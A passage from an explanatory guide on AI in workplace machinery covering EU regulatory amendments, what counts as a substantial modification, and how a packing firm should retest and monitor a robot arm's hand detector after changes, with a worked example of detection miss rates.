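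In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that the amendments leave workers' protection uncertain until 2028. Their example is an AI braking system on a forklift that fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The same amendments also postponed the high-risk duties for other products to 2 August 2028, so moving machinery out of the Act's direct reach doesn't by itself explain the delay. Their concern about what the rules will contain is stronger, because nobody yet knows exactly what the Commission will write.

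Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those developed under the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that the effect will depend on the final text. Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one.

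### When something changes after approval

A change can invalidate a safety case without altering the machine. Each change below would make at least one assumption in the packing firm's case unreliable:

| Change | What the firm can no longer assume | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A second warehouse | The lighting, layout and passing traffic are the same | Detection and handovers at the new bench |
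| More temporary workers | Packers wait for the arm | Handovers with people on a first shift |
| A new type of glove | The detector has seen this glove | The miss rate for that glove |
| A retrained detector | Earlier results describe the current model | All detector tests, on the installed equipment |
| A faster arm | The zone is large enough and packers react as before | Stopping, contact force and packers' behaviour |

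The law covers fewer changes. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the Machinery Regulation now defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further protective measures. A business that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software update can qualify, but a new workforce can't, because it doesn't modify the machine. An update that the manufacturer planned from the start doesn't qualify either, even if it gives the detector a new blind spot.

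AMLAS is stricter about updates, since its sixth stage applies again each time engineers install a new version. An overall score isn't enough for this check, because an update can reduce the total number of misses and still make the work more dangerous for one person. Suppose the old detector missed ten hands in a test, none of them belonging to the only packer who wears a splint. If the new detector misses eight hands and six of them are that packer's, the update has put that packer in more danger.

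Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks during operation whether the component still meets its requirements, and switches to a safer mode if it doesn't. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. For example, when doctors began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found that it could recognise a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the designers hadn't listed.

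Monitoring can also show that people are using a workstation in ways its designers did not expect. *Considering human/machine interactions* (Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues) describes a shared robot workstation where cameras tracked workers' positions. For each step of the task, the researchers listed the areas where the worker and the robot should be, then compared these with where they actually were. Fogliazza and colleagues caution that a mismatch is only a first hint of an unexpected hazard.

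Finding missed hands is harder, because the detector has no record of a hand it didn't see. The firm needs a separate source of information, such as a second sensor or a person who reviews a random sample of images. Suppose new gloves raise the miss rate from 0.2% to 2%, and a reviewer checks 100 random reaches each shift. If three misses within three shifts trigger an alarm, the chance of an alarm is about 94% in the first three shifts with the new gloves, and the chance of a false alarm in three ordinary shifts is about 2%.

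But by then the packers have completed 6,000 handovers. The detector has missed about 120 hands, and about six of those misses have led to fast contacts. The firm should have tested the gloves before issuing them.
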